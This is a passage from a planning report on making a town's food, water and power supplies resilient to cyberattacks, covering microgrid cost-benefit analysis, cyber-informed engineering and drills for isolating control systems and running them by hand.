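| Reserve for 30 days | 61.8 × 30 | About 1,850 tonnes |
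| Wheat for one year | 61.8 × 365 | About 22,500 tonnes |
| Land to grow a year's wheat at 3.5 tonnes per hectare | 22,500 ÷ 3.5 | About 6,400 hectares |

The reserve would fit in a silo 15 meters wide and 14 meters tall. At $250 a tonne, the wheat would cost about $460,000, or less than $5 per resident, not including the silo. The grain would last nine days longer than the three-week outage.

The fields would cover 64 square kilometers, about the area of a circle nine kilometers across. If farmers keep 5% of the harvest for seed and lose 10% to pests and spoilage, they need about 76 square kilometers. That is several times the land Boyd and Wilson calculated for a city of similar size, mainly because potatoes yield far more energy per hectare. But potatoes are harder to store than dry grain, which keeps for years without refrigeration.

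People can't stay healthy for long on wheat alone. An adequate reserve would also include beans, oil, a source of vitamin C, infant formula, and food for people who can't eat wheat.

Whole grain also needs milling. If a mill uses 70 kilowatt-hours per tonne, milling 62 tonnes a day takes about 4,300 kilowatt-hours, or 1,200 liters of diesel at the rate assumed earlier. A city without a mill that can run during a blackout should store part of its reserve as flour, which needs replacing more often than whole grain. A local mill or wholesaler could prevent waste by holding an extra month of stock and selling the oldest first.

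Keeping the whole reserve in one silo would create a new central point of failure, and grain stores also use computers that can be attacked. In September 2021, ransomware forced NEW Cooperative, a farmers' cooperative in Iowa, to take its systems offline, and staff had to find other ways to receive grain and send out animal feed. If the city divides its reserve equally among three sites that can unload by hand, it still has 20 days of food after losing one.

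### When the local harvest fails

Fields within a few kilometers of each other share the same weather. If drought cuts the city's harvest by 30%, the city loses 110 days of food, and the 30-day reserve covers about a quarter of that loss. The rest has to come from somewhere with better weather, so a city that relied entirely on nearby farms could be worse off in a drought than one with ordinary trade.

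Local farms also depend on distant suppliers. If each hectare of wheat takes 80 liters of diesel a year, 6,400 hectares need about 510,000 liters, ten times what the imaginary town's fuel tank holds. Biodiesel from Boyd and Wilson's canola could replace that fuel, but making it requires a processing plant and chemicals such as methanol. Without fertilizer, yields would fall, perhaps gradually in rich soil. If they fell to 2 tonnes per hectare, the city would need 11,300 hectares. Irrigated farms also need power for their pumps.

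A farm can store a season's fuel and fertilizer more easily than it can make them. Even with those supplies, local farming mainly protects against a long collapse of trade. For outages of the length assumed in the design basis, stored grain is cheaper than local farming and available immediately, wherever it was grown.

### Buying from several suppliers

Gomez, Mejia and colleagues (2021) tested whether varied sources protect American cities in *Supply chain diversity buffers cities against food shocks*. They used yearly records of food arriving in every US metropolitan area from 2012 to 2015, when drought affected much of the country, and modeled how the chance of a sharp drop in supply varied with the diversity of each city's sources. They measured diversity with the Shannon index:

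H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a city's food that comes from group i. Sources are grouped by how much they differ from the city in features such as distance, climate and type of economy. Four groups with 25% each give an H of 1.39, while one group with 85% and three with 5% each give 0.59.

Greater diversity increased cities' resistance to mild and moderate shocks by up to 15%. This is evidence for buying food from distant places as well as nearby ones. But four years of annual totals can't show whether a city ran short for three weeks. The index also doesn't measure reliance on shared software, so a city could score well even if its food comes from four climates but all depends on one wholesaler's computers.

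The other suppliers also need spare capacity. If a wholesaler with 30% of a city's trade stops delivering, the rest must ship 43% more to replace it. If the largest wholesaler has only 10% and stops, the rest must ship 11% more. Shops should therefore set up accounts with a second wholesaler in advance and ask how much it could deliver in an emergency.

### Handing out food without computers

If tills, card payments and delivery systems all fail, the city has to get 62 tonnes a day from the store to its residents. A 20-tonne truck could do this in four trips. With 20 collection points, each would receive about 3 tonnes a day and serve 5,000 people.

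Suppose the average household has 2.5 people and collects flour once a week. It would take home about 11 kilograms, and each distribution point would serve about 290 households a day. At two minutes per household, two desks could serve them all in under five hours. The whole city would need 40 people at the desks, plus drivers and people to unload the flour.

Shops may be better food collection points than new sites, because they already have staff, storage and customers nearby. They need paper price lists, cash for change and a rule for customers who have no cash. That rule could let people sign for a basic ration and pay later, with a fixed limit so that the shop knows how much it could lose. The city also needs a printed list of people who can't collect their own food, and someone has to keep it up to date and private.

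## Weighing the cost against the losses avoided

Paper stock and price lists cost so little that a town can adopt them without much analysis. A microgrid costs millions of dollars and may never face the attack its designers had in mind. Before buying one, a town should compare its yearly cost with the losses it would prevent, then check whether something cheaper would prevent the same losses.

### What the equipment costs

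The solar and battery prices below come from project records at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (Berkeley Lab, 2025) covers small systems, and *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) covers large plants. The microgrid range comes from a 2018 NREL study quoted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Microgrid Overview* (2024). The diesel price is an assumption that a buyer should replace with a local quotation.

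| Equipment | US price before tax credits | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Household solar, bought with cash | $3.50 per watt | 2024 |
| Household solar with a battery, bought with cash | $5.20 per watt | 2024 |
| Utility-scale solar | $1.22 per watt | 2024 |
| Battery at a large solar plant | $458 per kilowatt-hour | 2024 |
| Diesel generator, installed | $800 per kilowatt | Assumed |
| Complete microgrid | $2–5 million per megawatt | 2018 |

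Household solar costs nearly three times as much per watt as a large plant. The investment bank Lazard finds a smaller gap in the cost of electricity over a plant's lifetime. Its 2026 estimates are $40–98 per megawatt-hour for utility-scale solar and $88–197 for community and commercial systems, according to pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026).

Battery prices are harder to determine. Dardour and Zamora (2026) put a four-hour utility-scale battery at about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, apparently a worldwide figure. Yet *Cost Projections for Utility-Scale Battery Storage* (Cole, Ramasamy and Turan, 2025) projects US prices of $147 to $339 per kilowatt-hour even in 2035. A two-hour battery also costs more per kilowatt-hour than a four-hour one, because the inverter's cost depends on power, not energy.

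At these prices, the imaginary town's three 750-kilowatt generators would cost $1.8 million, and its 4-megawatt-hour battery would cost another $1.8 million. A $4 million budget would leave about $400,000 for the fuel tank, boundary switch, controller and engineering, which is tight. At Dardour and Zamora's price, the battery would cost $1.3 million less.

That budget excludes the town's 3 megawatts (MW) of solar panels, which would cost at least $3.7 million. The panels produce power every day, so the town can judge them separately by what they save on its electricity bill.

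### What an hour without power is worth

The value of lost load is the estimated cost to users of each kilowatt-hour not supplied. American utilities often take it from the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, a free online tool from Berkeley Lab. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) describes how the latest version works.

The researchers asked households whether they would pay a stated price for a backup service that prevented a particular outage. For a 24-hour outage, the prices ranged from $5 to $120. Businesses and other organizations instead added up their lost production and extra costs, such as overtime and spoiled materials, then subtracted savings such as unpaid wages. The researchers fitted equations to 4,156 household responses and 5,287 from other customers to predict the cost of an outage from its length and from customer characteristics such as electricity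 use, household income and industry.

| Length of outage | Cost per household | Household cost per kWh | Cost per other customer | Other customers' cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $20.59 | $548 | $358 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $5.03 | $3,571 | $100 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $3.07 | $7,708 | $52 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $2.18 | $13,878 | $31 |

Longer outages cost more in total but less per kilowatt-hour, partly because some of the harm, such as a ruined batch in a factory, happens at the start.

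Extending these figures to a two-week outage would be a mistake. Larsen and colleagues warn that they designed the surveys for local outages of up to 24 hours. Respondents may have little idea how a regional blackout would affect their suppliers or customers. The surveys also leave out effects on people who still have power. A restaurant that stays open may gain the customers of one that closes, but a factory with power may have to stop because its supplier has none.

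The estimate could be too high or too low. Most households said they would move temporarily if an outage lasted more than 24 hours, and most businesses said they would close, which might limit the cost of each further day. But moving is much harder if the whole region has lost power, and the harm grows once water and medicine run short. The surveys included a question about a three-day outage, but the calculator does not use the answers (Larsen 2025, *ICE Calculator 2.0*). Berkeley Lab is developing another method for long outages, which uses survey answers to calibrate a model of the regional economy and then simulates the power failure in it.

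A single value per kilowatt-hour also hides large differences within a critical load. Suppose losing tap water costs each of the town's 10,000 residents $50 a day, or $500,000 a day for the town. The pumps normally use 6,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so each kilowatt-hour is worth about $83. But lifting a rationed supply takes only about 136 kilowatt-hours a day. If rationed water avoids half the loss, each of those kilowatt-hours is worth about $1,800. The small well generator suggested earlier could therefore provide much of a microgrid's benefit at a fraction of its price.

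### When a microgrid pays for itself

To compare a microgrid with losses that occur in some years and not others, the town first converts its price into a yearly payment, as on a mortgage:

Yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A $4 million microgrid costs about $378,000 a year when spread over n = 20 years at an interest rate of r = 7%. If it protects an average load of 1 MW valued at $50 per kilowatt-hour, each hour of outage it prevents is worth $50,000, so it pays for itself by preventing 7.6 hours of outage a year. A two-week outage would cost $16.8 million, so a 2.2% yearly chance of one would also justify the price.

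The result depends heavily on the value of lost load.

| Value per kWh | Break-even hours per year | Break-even yearly chance of a two-week outage |
|---|---|---|
| $2.18, households in a 24-hour outage | 173 | 52% |
| $31, other customers in a 24-hour outage | 12 | 3.6% |
| $50 | 7.6 | 2.2% |
| $200 | 1.9 | 0.6% |

A microgrid for ordinary houses would rarely be worth its price on these figures, while one for a hospital and water pumps might be.

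The purchase price is only part of the cost. *Utility-Scale Battery Storage*, from NLR (formerly NREL), puts a battery's annual upkeep at 4% of its capital cost and its life at 15 years. If annual upkeep for the whole microgrid averages 3% of its capital cost, that adds $120,000 a year. The town will probably also have to replace the battery before the 20 years are over.

A microgrid can also save money between emergencies. Many utilities charge large customers for their highest demand each month. If the battery cuts that peak by 500 kilowatts and the charge is $15 per kilowatt, the town saves $90,000 a year. Three grid-connected microgrids in a California program saved 20% to 58% on energy and demand charges, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. For a 1 MW load paying 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be $210,000 to $610,000 a year, and the upper figure would cover the whole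 cost even without any outages. Three sites in one program are a weak basis for a forecast, though. Using the battery to save money can also leave it nearly empty when an outage begins.

Finally, the island may fail. The town has an 82% chance of keeping at least two of its three generators running for two weeks, based on the reliability figures given earlier. The table adds these corrections one at a time and counts an island that fails partway through as having supplied nothing.

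| Calculation | Net yearly cost | Break-even yearly chance of a two-week outage |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price only | $378,000 | 2.2% |
| Plus upkeep | $498,000 | 3.0% |
| Minus everyday savings | $408,000 | 2.4% |
| With an 82% chance that the island lasts | $408,000 | 3.0% |
| If half of the attacks also disable the island | $408,000 | 5.9% |

A 3% yearly chance means a 46% chance of at least one such outage in 20 years. The town breaks even on shorter outages only if they are more likely, with a yearly chance of about 3.8% for the ten-day outage in the design basis and 8.7% for the four-day one.

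These figures compare the microgrid with having no backup, but a hospital normally has a generator already. If every critical load had its own well-maintained generator and two weeks of fuel, each generator would have a 73% chance of lasting. The microgrid would add only nine percentage points, and the break-even chance would rise to 27% a year. A microgrid with more generators to share could do better. In NREL's simulation of military bases, the microgrid's advantage was about 18 points, which would bring the break-even chance down to 13%.

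For a town that starts with nothing, separate diesel generators may be the better purchase. About 1.8 MW of them would cost $1.4 million, or $179,000 a year including upkeep, and would break even at a 1.5% yearly chance, half the figure for the microgrid. The town could not move power between sites, but it would have no shared controller to protect.

### What separation gives up

Separate power supplies cannot share their reserves. Suppose 100 loads vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 100 kilowatts. Planners often keep a reserve of three standard deviations, which covers nearly all of the variation. The standard deviation of the combined load is

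√100 × 100 kW = 1,000 kW

Some loads fall while others rise, so a shared reserve needs to be only 3 MW. If each of the 100 loads has to keep its own 300 kW reserve, the total is 30 MW. At the assumed diesel price of $800 per kilowatt, the extra 27 MW would cost $21.6 million.

| Arrangement | Reserve in each group | Total reserve |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 loads | 3 MW | 3 MW |
| Ten groups of 10 | 0.95 MW | 9.5 MW |
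| 100 separate loads | 0.3 MW | 30 MW |

Although separate reserves add up to a larger total, they make a shortage somewhere more likely. If the variation follows a bell curve, the shared reserve is too small about 0.13% of the time. With separate reserves, each load has that same risk, so at least one of the 100 is short about 13% of the time. These shortages are small, while a shortage in the shared system could affect everyone.

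Loads are rarely independent, because events such as heat waves make many people turn on air conditioning at the same time. If the correlation between any two loads is 0.2, the shared reserve has to be 13.7 MW, and sharing saves about half of the 30 MW instead of the nine tenths it would save if loads were independent.

Microgrids that normally stay connected to the grid need their own reserve only while islanded, when they can also disconnect noncritical loads. For a town that expects to island, groups of about ten are often a reasonable compromise because they need less than a third of the reserve that fully separate supplies would.

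### Cheaper measures and the attacks they stop

The Department of Energy says communities should also consider alternatives to microgrids, such as strengthening existing lines, protecting power plants against weather and adding lines for redundancy. Several of the measures described in earlier sections cost far less. The costs in this table are planning assumptions for the town, except the first, which is close to what Algonac, Michigan, approved for its water plant.

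| Measure | Cost | Helps against | Doesn't help against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | $10,000 per plant | Attackers who search for exposed equipment | Intruders who come through the office network or a supplier |
| Mechanical safeguards | $2,000 per pump | Commands that would wreck equipment | Commands that only stop it |
| Spare controllers and clean backups | $50,000, plus $10,000 a year | Long repairs after an attack | Loss of the main grid |
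| Manual controls and drills | $40,000 a year | Loss of automatic control | Loss of power, or too few staff |
| A stronger central grid | Millions, shared by many customers | Overloads and the loss of one line | An attacker in control of the whole grid |
| Microgrid | $4 million | Loss of grid power from any cause | Attacks on the microgrid itself |

The cheapest measure that works depends on the attack. Suppose attackers wipe the controllers at the substation that supplies the town's critical loads, and the repair takes ten days. With spares and clean backups, the utility's staff could finish in two. The faster repair would avoid $9.6 million in losses, valuing lost power at $50 per kilowatt-hour. The spares and backups cost about $17,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such an attack is at least 0.2%. For the microgrid to pay for itself against the same attack,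 that chance would have to be at least 3.8%.

Buying the spares also reduces the benefit of a microgrid. With the outage shortened to two days, a microgrid would break even only if the yearly chance of such an outage were at least 17%. A town should therefore add the cheap measures first and then calculate what further losses a microgrid would prevent.

But spares wouldn't help if the substation were intact and the main grid were down. Of the measures in the table, only the microgrid gives the town its own power in a regional outage. Strengthening the central grid could make that outage less likely and would benefit far more people, but one town can't do it alone. If a $50 million program served a million people, it would cost $50 each, compared with $400 per resident for the town's microgrid. To be the better choice, the program would have to make a long outage much less likely, and a town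 can't easily check whether it does.

### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory developed cyber-informed engineering, a method for finding inexpensive physical protections. Engineers using it assume that attackers will get into a control system, and they change the equipment so that the worst outcome can't happen. Ordinary cybersecurity, by contrast, is meant to keep attackers out or detect them inside. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* describes "engineered controls" that act on the physical process or the algorithms that run it.

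Lampe and Wright (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, apply the method to a station that raises water pressure. A cloud service will monitor and control its pumps. The supplier has mature security practices, the connection is encrypted, and the utility monitors the traffic. An ordinary security review might consider only these protections.

The engineers then suppose that an attacker has defeated all of this. In the worst case they identify, the attacker switches the pumps on and off quickly until they break, causing an 18-month outage. They propose a timer relay, a simple device with no network connection that can enforce a minimum wait between starts. An attacker could still stop the pumps, but staff could then run them by hand.

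Suppose the relay costs $2,000 to install and lasts ten years, and temporary pumps would cost $1,000 a day for 18 months. The relay would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack were only about 0.05%, or once in 1,900 years.

The method has 12 principles, several of which lead to different kinds of savings:

- Design simplification removes features the station doesn't need. The team in the example rejected a networked variable-speed drive and chose a relay that can only turn the pump on or off. This leaves an attacker with fewer ways to interfere, but the pump may draw more current when it starts, so an islanded town might need a larger generator.
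- Interdependency evaluation asks what happens if the cloud service fails without any attack.
- Planned resilience prepares staff to keep working after a failure. The utility in the example has a contract that can staff manual operation for up to two weeks. That covers the ten-day outage in the design basis but not the three-week one.

Written procedures are usually cheap, but Idaho National Laboratory considers them less effective than removing a hazard, substituting something safer or adding an engineered control. A rule against starting a pump too often, for example, won't stop an attacker from doing so. The laboratory also says the method complements cybersecurity standards rather than replacing them. A timer relay can protect a pump from being restarted too often, but it doesn't protect customers' data, and an attacker can still wear out the staff by repeatedly turning the pump off.

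The pump station is a teaching example, so it doesn't show how much money the method saves in practice. The reasoning is still persuasive where a cheap device prevents a very expensive failure. It is less useful when the harm comes from losing a service rather than from a broken machine, because a relay can't supply electricity during an outage.

Cyber-informed engineering weakens one argument for decentralization. If physical limits prevent lasting damage at a large central plant, an attack on it causes a shorter outage, so building many small plants instead has less benefit.

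### Who pays and who is protected

Households that buy their own protection tend to be richer than their neighbors. Berkeley Lab found that American households installing solar in 2024 had a median income 39% above the median for their county. Single-family detached houses accounted for 92% of home installations, so people in apartments rarely had the option. Poorer households were more likely to need financing, and borrowers paid a median of $4.70 per watt, compared with $3.50 for cash buyers, partly because of loan fees.

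Private backup can also raise other people's bills. Suppose 100,000 customers share $100 million a year in fixed grid costs, or $1,000 each. If 10,000 of them install equipment that halves their payments, the other 90,000 must each pay about $56 more to make up the difference. The 10,000 would still rely on the grid whenever their own equipment failed.

Giving each of the town's 4,000 households its own solar and battery system would be fairer, but it would cost about $150 million, nearly 40 times the price of the microgrid. This assumes systems of the median size, 7.2 kilowatts, at about $37,000 each. The microgrid would protect the hospital, the water pumps and a public building where people can charge phones and run medical devices, which would help residents who could never afford a battery. If everyone in the town shared the microgrid's net cost, each resident would pay about $41 a year.

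Valuing outages in dollars can favor richer areas. The ICE Calculator bases household values on what people say they would pay to avoid an outage, and people with more money can offer more. Suppose a household that earns $40,000 a year would pay $40 to avoid a day without power, and one that earns $160,000 would pay $80. A utility that ranks projects by dollars saved would protect the second household first, even though the first would lose more than a third of a day's income and the second less than a fifth. The calculator can now show costs relative to income, and Larsen notes that this may change which areas get priority.

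A utility could avoid much of this problem if it ranked critical services by how many people depend on them, including people who can't leave home. It should also publish who is outside the protected area, since those residents may otherwise assume the microgrid will supply them.

### Deciding when the chance of an attack is unknown

No cyberattack described earlier cut off a region's power for two weeks, so the yearly probability can't be estimated from past attacks. But the town only needs to decide whether it is above or below the break-even figure of 3%. Officials who think the probability is between 0.01% and 1% can reject the microgrid on these numbers without a better estimate, while a range of 1% to 10% leaves the decision open.

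Preventing outages from other causes also adds to the microgrid's value. If it would also prevent three hours of storm outages a year, worth $150,000, the chance of a two-week outage would need to be only 1.9%, rather than 3.0%, to justify building it. Storm records are much better than records of cyberattacks, so a project that nearly pays for itself on storms alone is a safer choice than one that depends on a guess about attackers.

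The town can also compare its options without assigning probabilities. The table shows the total cost over 20 years, in millions of dollars, for each of three scenarios. Each total is the sum of the yearly payments and the losses, with no discount for later years.

| Choice | No long outage | Ten-day outage from wiped controllers | Two-week grid outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
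| Spares and backups | 0.3 | 2.7 | 17.1 |
| Spares, backups and a microgrid | 8.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

One rule for such cases is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more an option costs the town than the one that turns out to be best. The maximum regret is $9.3 million for doing nothing, $8.5 million for buying everything, and $5.6 million for buying only spares and backups, so under this rule the town would buy only spares and backups.

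At $100 per kilowatt-hour, the losses double, so the rule favors adding the microgrid. But the rule gives a disaster the same weight whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million, so anyone can justify almost any purchase by adding a sufficiently terrible case to the table. It works best as a check on the break-even calculation, with the table limited to attacks already in the design basis.

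A town can also buy part of a microgrid now, installing the boundary switch and a connection point for a portable generator and leaving space for a battery. If these cost $150,000, the town would pay about $14,000 a year. It could add the rest if storms become more frequent, batteries get cheaper or attackers cause a long outage elsewhere. Waiting is risky because suppliers may need many months to deliver the equipment, and after a major attack other towns would be ordering it too.

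## Testing that the system works when disconnected

A town that buys a microgrid and spare controllers is relying on them to work in conditions the town has never experienced. Suppose an untested system has a 60% chance of lasting through a two-week outage, and regular testing would raise that to the 82% calculated earlier. If such an outage has a 3% chance of happening each year and would cost $16.8 million, testing is worth about $111,000 a year. The 60% is a guess, but an owner who has never disconnected the site can't make a better estimate.

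### The CI Fortify guidance

Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), operators should be able to isolate their vital control systems for three months while critical services continue, and to rebuild those systems completely. CISA launched an American program with the same name in May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes the American program's worst case, in which operators can't trust their phones, internet, vendors or upstream suppliers, and attackers are already inside the operational technology (OT). Operators should plan to keep essential services running under these conditions for weeks or months. They should also be ready to switch to manual control if isolation fails, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners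 published a detailed guide to isolation.

An isolated site can still draw power from the main grid if the grid is working. Islanding for three months is much harder. The imaginary town would need about 320,000 liters of diesel in average weather, more than six times what its tank holds. A test report should therefore give separate results for isolation and islanding.

### A test in seven steps

The order below follows the guidance, but the pass marks are planning assumptions for the town.

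| Step | Pass mark | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the critical customers and minimum service | Each customer has agreed to a figure, such as 600 kW for the hospital | A customer needs something nobody listed, such as cooling |
| 2. Map connections | The drill finds no link missing from the list | A contractor's forgotten modem still responds |
| 3. Cut them | All links are off within 30 minutes, and nobody outside can reach a controller | Staff can't log in, because an office server checks their passwords |
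| 4. Run on local supply | Minimum service continues for 72 hours | Backup batteries die before the generators take over |
| 5. Switch to manual control | Each shift maintains minimum service without the central controls | Every shift phones the same person for help |
| 6. Restore controllers | Staff rebuild a wiped controller in four hours without the vendor | The software needs a distant license server |
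| 7. Reconnect | Each link shows a day of normal traffic before the next one opens | A breaker trips, or unknown traffic appears |

The map in step 2 should include the office network services that the control system uses, such as password checks, clocks and shared storage. A short list is probably incomplete. A Forescout analysis reported in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) found that control equipment often shares network segments with other business devices.

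For step 3, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends cutting connections in stages, with the trigger for each stage agreed in advance. In its example, a power company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, then every link between office and control networks. It then cuts the less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The 30-minute limit covers the whole sequence in an emergency, because the design basis allows less than an hour between a break-in and its first physical effect.

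The final step in disconnecting the system should be physical. Software settings can separate two networks that share equipment, but an intruder who controls that equipment can change them back. Staff should also keep a paper copy of the plan, because they may not be able to reach the computer that stores it after the disconnection.

### What military blackout exercises found

US military bases have the most experience with step 4. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has disconnected 33 installations from the grid since 2018, for up to 15 hours each, according to the MIT News article *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. The military calls these black-start exercises, although they mostly test whether backup generators start and power their buildings, not whether staff can restart a whole network.

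Planners study each building beforehand, but base staff run the exercise and get little warning. At Fort Stewart in Georgia, staff knew the month but not the day. The power went off at 8:30 a.m. on April 8, 2026, for an eight-hour test with more than 15 evaluators watching, the U.S. Army reports.

The exercises exposed many ordinary faults:

- Old backup batteries failed, and whole communications rooms shut down.
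- Generators stopped because nobody had serviced or refueled them.
- Some generators supplied only part of a building that staff thought they covered completely.
- Computer rooms overheated because their air conditioning had no backup power.

A Department of Energy (2025) presentation adds that some bases had no refueling plan or had never tested theirs, and that their bulk fuel supplies had no backup power. Sewage sometimes began to overflow soon after the power went out.

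Routine tests had missed such problems. In *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*, Gest (2025) explains that some bases ran their generators for a few minutes each month without fully disconnecting from the utility, so nobody learned which equipment had backup power. Short tests of single buildings also hide how buildings depend on each other, as Stapleton (2020), in *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug*, found after a New Jersey base went without grid power for over 12 hours.

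Even a 15-hour test is too short to test endurance. The table shows the chance that a generator breaks down during a test, calculated from the average running times given earlier.

| Generator | 15-hour test | 72-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| Well maintained | 1% | 6% |
| Poorly maintained | 22% | 69% |

The pass mark is 72 hours because a neglected generator would usually pass a 15-hour test but fail a 72-hour one. The Texas Military Department's *Powering Through the Dark* describes an exercise that lasted three days, so tests of about that length are possible.

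The exercises provide good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often. Fort Stewart's exercise had no pass or fail grade, and bases can prepare for months. Fort Stewart tested one circuit at each of its two posts every month for a year beforehand, but staff still had to get a generator working again on the day of the exercise.

### Manual control in Ukraine

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The companies sent line workers into the field and restored power within hours, according to E&E News. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* notes that the attackers had tried to slow the response by blocking customers' outage reports to one utility. A year later, malware called Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv, and staff restored it by hand in about an hour.

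These recoveries required switches that people could operate on site and enough workers who knew how to use them. They also required a working grid, which was available because the attackers had disconnected customers without destroying the power stations. Manual control therefore worked well for a central system with no islands.

After the 2015 attack, power was restored before the controls were repaired. The attackers had also damaged communication equipment at substations, and a US government alert said two months later that the companies were still operating under constraints. Manual switching can also be dangerous if protective relays are disabled. Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had tried to disable them, which could have led workers to damage equipment as they restored power. A drill should therefore include checking the protection at each substation before anyone closes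 a breaker.

### How long operators could work by hand

Few industrial sites are confident that they could keep this up. SANS surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners in 2026 and asked whether their critical operations could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know, according to Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*

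Forty-eight hours is a low threshold. Respondents said 31% of ransomware incidents left a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. The survey doesn't show how many of the 15% could last through the ten-day outage in the design basis.

Senior executives were much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all respondents expected production to continue if attackers took over the whole office network, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). But only 14% reported routine technical tests. The two groups answered different questions, and SANS did not say how many executives took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

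Both surveys record opinions, not measured performance. SANS sells security training, and several of the survey's sponsors sell monitoring tools, so they have an interest in bad news. That 40% didn't know is still a strong argument for drills. A 2023 SANS survey found that 56% of organizations had a practiced plan for reduced or manual operation. That question set no minimum duration, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't prove that skills have declined.

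Manual skills fade when automation does the daily work, and they may depend on very few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Only 58% of the executives' incident drills required plant managers and front-line operators to attend, compared with 83% for office IT security staff. A good drill includes the people who will turn the valves but leaves out the most experienced one, so that the others have to manage without that person.

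Decentralized systems are harder to staff. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A central plant with three such posts needs about 13 people, while 20 small sites with one post each need 84. Overtime can cover a shortage of staff for three days but not for three months. Small sites therefore need simple local controls that run without constant attention, such as float switches on tanks and droop control on generators. The test should measure how often someone has to visit each site.

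### Restoring controllers from checked backups

An isolated control system may already contain an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore tells operators to keep tested offline backups and spare equipment that staff can reach quickly. To check a backup, staff can load it onto an isolated spare controller, compare the program with an approved copy, and see whether it operates a test pump or breaker correctly. They should keep copies from several dates, because the latest may have been made after the attacker got in.

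During the drill, staff also have to show that they can restore a controller without outside help. CISA advises operators to look for recovery procedures that depend on license servers or business networks, according to the law firm Crowell. Staff can time one restoration to estimate how long the rest would take. If one restoration takes four hours and the town has 12 controllers and two trained teams, restoring them all would take about 24 hours.

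### The RADICS trials on Plum Island

The hardest test is to restore power while attackers are still active. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran this kind of test in a program called RADICS, holding seven exercises between 2017 and 2020. Most took place on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York, where researchers built a small separate grid.

In the scenario for the fourth exercise, held in November 2018, a region had been without power for a month. More than 100 people took part. Grid operators had to start two mock utilities from diesel generators, energize a chain of substations, and supply a building that the government had declared critical, while a hostile team kept attacking them. Fan-powered inflatable figures on the building showed whether it had electricity.

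Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that one utility first restored the building's power by hand, assuming that no computer could be trusted. Later the two utilities struggled to synchronize their grids. A data-wiping attack then forced them to rebuild much of their network configuration, and one utility lost power altogether. The teams got power back to the building by the end of the seventh day.

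This success doesn't show how likely recovery would be in a real attack, because the hostile team adjusted its attacks to keep the result close. The delays are more informative. The researchers spent a day chasing an intrusion that turned out to be an ordinary grid anomaly. Their tools often needed an expert to adjust them on site, which took an hour or two on the island but could take days in a regional blackout.

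DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports that by the last exercise, in October 2020, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard could run the tools themselves. It also notes that a utility without its central control software could spend weeks modeling tens of thousands of points on the grid before restoring it, although a prototype tool cut the modeling time to minutes or less. A town's microgrid has the advantage of being small enough to map on paper, but the Plum Island grid had only 40 or 50 breakers and still took days to restore under attack.

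### The risks of testing a live service

Plum Island was safe to attack because nobody relied on its test grid. *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, points out that few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. Disconnecting a live site also has risks. During one military exercise, a fire-suppression system went off by accident and covered a hangar in foam.

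A town can reduce the danger by starting with one noncritical circuit, choosing mild weather and keeping the grid connection ready. Before the hospital takes part, it should have a portable generator on site and agree on conditions for stopping the test. If the 1-megawatt critical load then lost power for half an hour, the outage would cost about $25,000 at the $50 per kilowatt-hour used earlier. That figure doesn't include harm to patients, so operating rooms and ventilators need their own working backup throughout the test.

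Early military exercises of this kind cost $250,000 to $500,000 each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is more than testing is worth to the town in the earlier example. A town would need a much smaller drill that relies mainly on its own staff.

Decentralization makes live testing easier, because a failed test at one of 50 sites affects few customers. The operator can also learn about the whole fleet from a sample. If ten of the 50 sites have the same fault, testing ten at random has a 92% chance of finding it. But testing sites one at a time can hide dependencies, since all 50 may depend on the same fuel truck. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together.

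### What isolation costs

An isolated site stops receiving security updates, so a flaw that becomes public in the first week could go unpatched for three months. Outsiders can't easily exploit the flaw during isolation, but staff still have to move files on USB drives, which can carry malicious software. The computer that scans those drives may also be out of date. Before reconnecting, staff need to install the missed updates and check the equipment for intruders.

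Disconnecting also stops outside monitoring, so the shared security provider described earlier would be unable to monitor any of the 100 plants just when an attack was most likely. Each site therefore needs some monitoring of its own. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, can keep sending readings out, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations.

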